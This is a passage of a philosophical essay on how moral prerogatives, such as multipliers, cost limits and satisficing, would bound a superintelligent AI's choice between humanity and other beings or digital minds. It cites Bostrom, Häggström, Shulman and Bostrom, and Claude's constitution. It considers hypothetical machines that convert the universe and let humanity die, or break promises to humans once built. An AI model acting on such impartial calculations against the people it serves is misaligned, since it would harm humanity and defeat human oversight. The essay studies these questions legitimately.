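Greaves and MacAskill take this objection seriously but think that avoiding it may have unacceptable implications. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a modest benefit that is certain. Each gamble has a slightly smaller chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize, until the chance is tiny and the prize enormous. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must, if her preferences are consistent, refuse to move on at some step. At that step, no increase in the prize, however large,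 makes up for her for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.

A cutoff also treats people who act together differently from people who act alone. On the earlier figures, a government that spends $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is above the cutoff. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000 instead, each reduces the risk by one in ten billion, which is below it. Each donor may then ignore her gift's effect on the risk, although together the donors would reduce it as much as the government does. A defender of the cutoff could judge each gift as part of what the whole group does, but the cutoff would then protect only people who act alone, such as the woman asked to die for a reduction of one in a hundred million.

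## How much room each rule leaves an AI that favours humanity

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked what goal designers should give a machine far more capable than any human. They could tell it to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. But the right act might be a disaster for humanity. If the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine might turn all the matter it can reach into computers that generate pleasure as efficiently as possible. Simulating human brains is probably not the most efficient way to do that, so everyone would probably die.

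Bostrom therefore also considered a less demanding goal. The AI would choose, from the acts that are morally permissible for it, the one that best fits humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this term for, roughly, what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom noted that this goal leaves ample room for human wishes if an act need only respect a few basic constraints to be permissible, and little or none if only the best act is permissible. Most rules for prerogatives fall between those extremes, so the goal's value to humanity depends on how large prerogatives are.

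### One case under every rule

Suppose that humanity and a population of other beings both face destruction, and an AI can save only one of them. To keep the numbers small, let each life be worth 10 units and divide every total by the number of humans alive. If the AI saves the others, humanity loses 10. If it saves humanity, the others lose L, which may be 12, 30, 150 or 10^12. These losses equal 1.2, 3, 15 and 10^11 other lives for each human life. The table shows whether each rule permits the AI to save humanity.

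| Rule | Largest permissible L | L = 12 | L = 30 | L = 150 | L = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 10 | No | No | No | No |
| Comparative satisficing, f of two thirds | 15 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheffler's multiplier, M of 10 | 100 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Portmore's two rankings, weight of 10 | 100 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hurka and Shubert's permission, worth ten | 100 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
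| Growing multiplier, 20 at this loss | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost limit K of 5 | No limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplier or cost limit, counting only the AI's own cost of 0 | 10 | No | No | No | No |

Only the cost limit lets the AI save humanity in all four cases. With eight billion people alive, the last figure for L comes to 8 × 10^20 lives. This is fewer than the 10^24 future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, so the figure is less absurd than it looks. Without a cost limit, M would have to be at least 100 billion.

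Bostrom added that people stand to lose more than their ordinary lives, because a friendly superintelligence could give them far longer and richer ones. If each person would lose the equivalent of a thousand ordinary lives, then c is 10,000, and an M of 10 permits an L of up to 100,000. Saving humanity is then permissible in the third case but not in the fourth.

The multiplier and cost-limit rows above the last row assume that all living people have lent the AI their prerogatives and that these add up. This assumption matters because Bostrom words his goal in terms of what is permissible for the AI, which may have nothing to lose. Humanity's extrapolated volition is only hypothetical, so it does not supply the missing consent.

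If the cost limit K applies to humanity's pooled loss, a headache for everyone exceeds it, because a headache is 0.01 units on this scale and eight billion of them come to 80 million units. The AI could then refuse to save any number of other beings in order to spare each person a headache. The cost limit and the growing multiplier therefore have to apply to what each person would lose.

What satisficing requires depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing, as with the drowning woman, but not on whose cost counts. If humanity were safe, and the AI could save the others only by using up the Earth, satisficing would require it to use up the Earth in all four cases. Bostrom's pleasure-producing machine is closer to this situation than to the rescue, because people are alive before it acts.

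The AI would also have to act on its own beliefs about which ethical theory is true. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to there being a cost limit and a 10% chance to an M of 10 with no limit. In the fourth case, saving humanity is probably permissible. But saving the others is permissible on both theories, since a prerogative never forbids the best act. An AI that avoids every serious risk of acting wrongly would therefore let humanity die. Trading the probability of wrongdoing against its severity, as Bostrom thought a sensible agent must, doesn't help much here, because if there is no cost limit, saving humanity would mean wrongly abandoning 100 billion lives for each life saved.

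Under his goal, the AI must also shut itself down if any part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning. There may be no fact about whether M is 10 or 1,000. If so, an AI that had to choose when L is 150 might find that "permissible" has no definite meaning there and shut itself down.

### Keeping one galaxy

Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine converts almost the whole accessible universe but leaves the Milky Way for humanity. A hundred billion galaxies would still go to the greater good, and human civilisations could last for billions of years in the remaining one. He was inclined to prefer this to the best outcome. He accepted that anyone with this preference does not always put moral permissibility first, but he thought it "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

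Häggström (2014) disagreed in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He argued that Bostrom's choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to it. On Häggström's illustrative figures, Bostrom would choose 10^24 thriving beings there over 10^45 even happier ones. Häggström thought this would be far worse than any other immoral act ever committed on Earth. He compared the defence that the galaxy is only a small fraction of the universe to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admitted, though, that he shares the preference for keeping the galaxy.

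Appealing to the tiny fraction that humanity would keep is satisficing reasoning. Suppose f is two thirds and the machine would produce almost nothing of value if it did nothing. If the Milky Way were the only galaxy, keeping it for people would be wrong, because 10^24 is a minute part of 10^45. If there were two more galaxies that went to the greater good whatever happened here, keeping the Milky Way would become permissible, because two thirds of the possible good would be secure. Yet people and the beings who could replace them would have exactly as much at stake as before. With a hundred billion galaxies, people could keep about 33 billion.

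Under a multiplier, the test is how much this galaxy would be worth to others, regardless of the other galaxies. On Häggström's figures, L is 10^45 lives and c is 10^24, so M must be at least L/c, or 10^21. The required M is the same for every galaxy because L/c doesn't depend on how many galaxies there are.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles to define how good a future is. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the best future, with near-term extinction otherwise, is better than getting the other future for certain. On this scale, every gain of 10% of the best future's value is equally large, so the last galaxy adds as much as the first. If keeping the Milky Way makes the outcome worse by one part in a hundred billion, an impartial agent should accept any extinction risk below one in a hundred billion to convert it too.

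If people relied on a multiplier, a smaller preserve would help only because others would lose less. The next table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of how many lives each place could hold with and without digital minds. It treats the two estimates as alternatives and counts every life equally.

| What humanity keeps | Lives that digital minds could have there | M needed if all future human lives there count towards c | M needed if only the eight billion people now alive count |
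|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 10^18 | 10,000 | About 10^8 |
| The solar system | 10^30 | 1,000 | About 10^20 |
| The Milky Way | 10^45 | 10^9 | About 10^35 |

If only living people count, because only they can lend the AI their prerogatives, they need a vastly smaller multiplier to claim the Earth than to claim the galaxy. But an M of 10 is still far too small for them to keep the Earth.

A cost limit gives an AI a stronger case for keeping the Earth for humanity than for keeping the rest of the galaxy. If humanity kept nothing, each person would die, and that loss might exceed K. But if she can live well on the Earth, giving up the rest of the galaxy may be a loss below K, in which case the AI has to give it away. Someone who thinks K is low enough that losing a longer and richer life would exceed it could still defend keeping the galaxy.

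In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the participant diegocaleiro was shocked by Häggström's objection. He thought that if people managed to build a machine that spread good through more than 99.9% of the universe, it would be inhuman to deny them one galaxy. He argued, among other things, that the universe may be infinite, in which case no finite amount of good changes the total. Another participant replied that no finite act would then matter at all. This reply seems right, since the argument would equally excuse a machine that kept every galaxy within reach and wasted them all.

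His better argument was that people are more likely to build such a machine if they can expect to keep something. This argument doesn't depend on a prerogative. Promising people one galaxy gives up a hundred-billionth of the possible good, so the promise is impartially worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than about one part in a hundred billion. It almost certainly would, because few people would knowingly build a machine that will kill them. Bostrom similarly thought that it could be morally better to promote a less ambitious goal that has a real chance of being adopted. But once built, a purely consequentialist machine would have no reason to keep the promise unless breaking it made later cooperation harder. The argument therefore works only if the machine treats promises as binding in themselves.

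### Sharing resources with digital minds

People may have to share resources with digital minds long before anyone can divide up galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that such minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. They might need fewer resources to stay alive, feel more intense pleasure, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. For example, the energy that sustains one person for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. The ratio L/c is then 120, so even an M of 100 would not allow the person to keep the energy.

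Shulman and Bostrom compared three policies, which would give humanity all resources, none of them or 0.01%, with the rest going to super-beneficiaries. They estimated that, on a total utilitarian view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For people it might be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because 0.01% of the wealth that digital minds could create would be far more than people have today.

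The result under a multiplier depends on r, the number of times more benefit the digital minds would get from all the resources than people would. In this example, M is 10, everybody's prerogative counts, and a 0.01% share of the resources is worth exactly 90% as much to people as all of them.

| r | If humanity must get all or nothing | If a 0.01% share is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | May keep everything | Must accept the small share |
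| 1,000 | Must give up everything | Gets the small share, which is the best outcome |
| 50,000 | Must give up everything | May keep the small share |
| 1 million | Must give up everything | Must give up everything |

When r is 5, the option of sharing makes it wrong for humanity to keep everything, because people would lose only a tenth of what they value and digital minds would gain almost five times as much as people get from all the resources. But for larger values of r, sharing protects people far better than the multiplier does alone. Leaving people a small share is impartially best until r reaches 9,000, and an M of 10 extends that protection to 90,000.

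When r is a million, an M of 10 no longer protects even the 0.01% share that people keep. That share would be worth 100 times as much to the digital minds as everything is to people, and people would lose only 90% of what everything is worth to them by giving it up. If people asked for only one part in a million, and that were still worth 90% as much to them as everything, an M of 10 would let them keep it until r reached nine million. The fraction matters here only because it determines L. A satisficer, by contrast, would accept the 0.01% share however large r became.

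Shulman and Bostrom also thought that committing to a compromise in advance would hedge against moral error, respect people's different moral views and reduce conflict. The hedge depends on how an agent deals with moral uncertainty. If the AI gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance and maximises expected value, it still counts a billionfold advantage for the digital minds as ten-millionfold and gives them everything. If it divides resources in proportion to its confidence in each view, people keep most of them. Shulman and Bostrom thought it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing people, even if using them all for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

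#### Before and after the digital minds exist

On a strict person-affecting view, nobody loses anything if people never create super-beneficiaries. Humanity may then keep every galaxy, and L is 0 unless other beings already live there. Shulman and Bostrom noted that this reasoning no longer applies once super-beneficiaries exist, and that on a simple utilitarian view people would then have to hand over all their resources and die out as soon as they stopped being useful. People who want a large prerogative therefore have a reason to decide how many digital minds to create, and of what kind, before creating any.

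In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh people: each mind might benefit more from resources than any person could, or the minds might be very numerous. Under Scheffler's rule the difference is irrelevant because L is a sum. But on a non-aggregative view, a single mind with a million times as much to lose could outweigh a person's claim to stay alive, and numbers alone could not. Someone who holds such a view can therefore resist the claims of a large population of humanlike digital minds more easily than those of one very happy machine.

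#### Reasons to favour people

Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether people could claim a special privilege. On many non-consequentialist views, giving away your own possessions is good but not required, and taking other people's possessions to give to someone else is wrong. It would therefore be wrong for an AI to seize people's homes or savings for the greater good. These views give people a weaker claim to the rest of the universe, which nobody owns yet.

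Another possible reason is that communities, or even species, may favour their own members, much as states give more generous welfare to citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warned that people have used similar claims to justify oppressing many groups. This reason also suits an AI badly. It would allow humans to favour one another, but an AI isn't human, and its own kind might be the digital minds.

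The AI could instead claim to belong to the human community because of the work it does there. But Shulman and Bostrom noted that any principle favouring members of a community would also cover digital minds who work there as advisers, administrators or personal assistants. A person may have closer ties to these minds than to strangers on the other side of the world.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a majority of digital minds who are content with their lives and want to preserve people's rights and privileges. If those minds freely accept the sacrifice, people no longer need a prerogative to refuse it, just as nobody wrongs a volunteer by accepting her help. But the minds' creators would have built in that willingness. The two thought this less troubling than engineering a child's character, because programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences and could add this one without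 causing inner conflict. While that answers the worry that such minds would be unhappy, it doesn't answer the worry that their consent excuses nothing, because if it did excuse something, anyone could avoid a duty to a being by first making it willing to go without.

### What Anthropic's guidance asks of its model

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. It counts harms to users, third parties, society and "non-human beings" as costs of an action. It also lists values that Claude may have to weigh against one another, including individual wellbeing, people's autonomy, and the welfare of animals and all sentient beings. The list is in no particular order and gives no weights.

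Two statements in the guidance suggest very different permissions. Under the first, Claude must try to act in the most beneficial way when a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society. Taken literally, this is consequentialism, and it forbids the AI in the rescue case to save humanity at any of the four values of L. In the second, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect other people. A contractor doesn't have to build whatever would do the most good, so an AI that followed this model would be permitted to save humanity in all four cases, provided that it harmed nobody.

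Anthropic's guidance for Claude deals mainly with everyday requests, such as questions about dangerous household chemicals, so it would be unfair to expect it to answer questions about galaxies. Still, it lists factors that a simple multiplier leaves out. The probability, severity and breadth of a harm all help to determine L, but Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether anyone consented and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone else cause it. It also holds Claude to a higher standard when nobody asked for the action. Scheffler's original rule draws none of these distinctions. Under Anthropic's guidance, an AI that harmed other beings on its own initiative to benefit people would need a stronger justification than one that did so on request.

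Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people, though it does want Claude to avoid causing the company legal or reputational harm.

According to a commentary described in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution relies mostly on broad standards instead of clear-cut rules. A multiplier or a cost limit is a clear-cut rule, whereas an instruction to weigh human and non-human interests with good judgement lets the model choose the number. Two models trained on the same text could then reach opposite verdicts when L is 30 without either disobeying its instructions.
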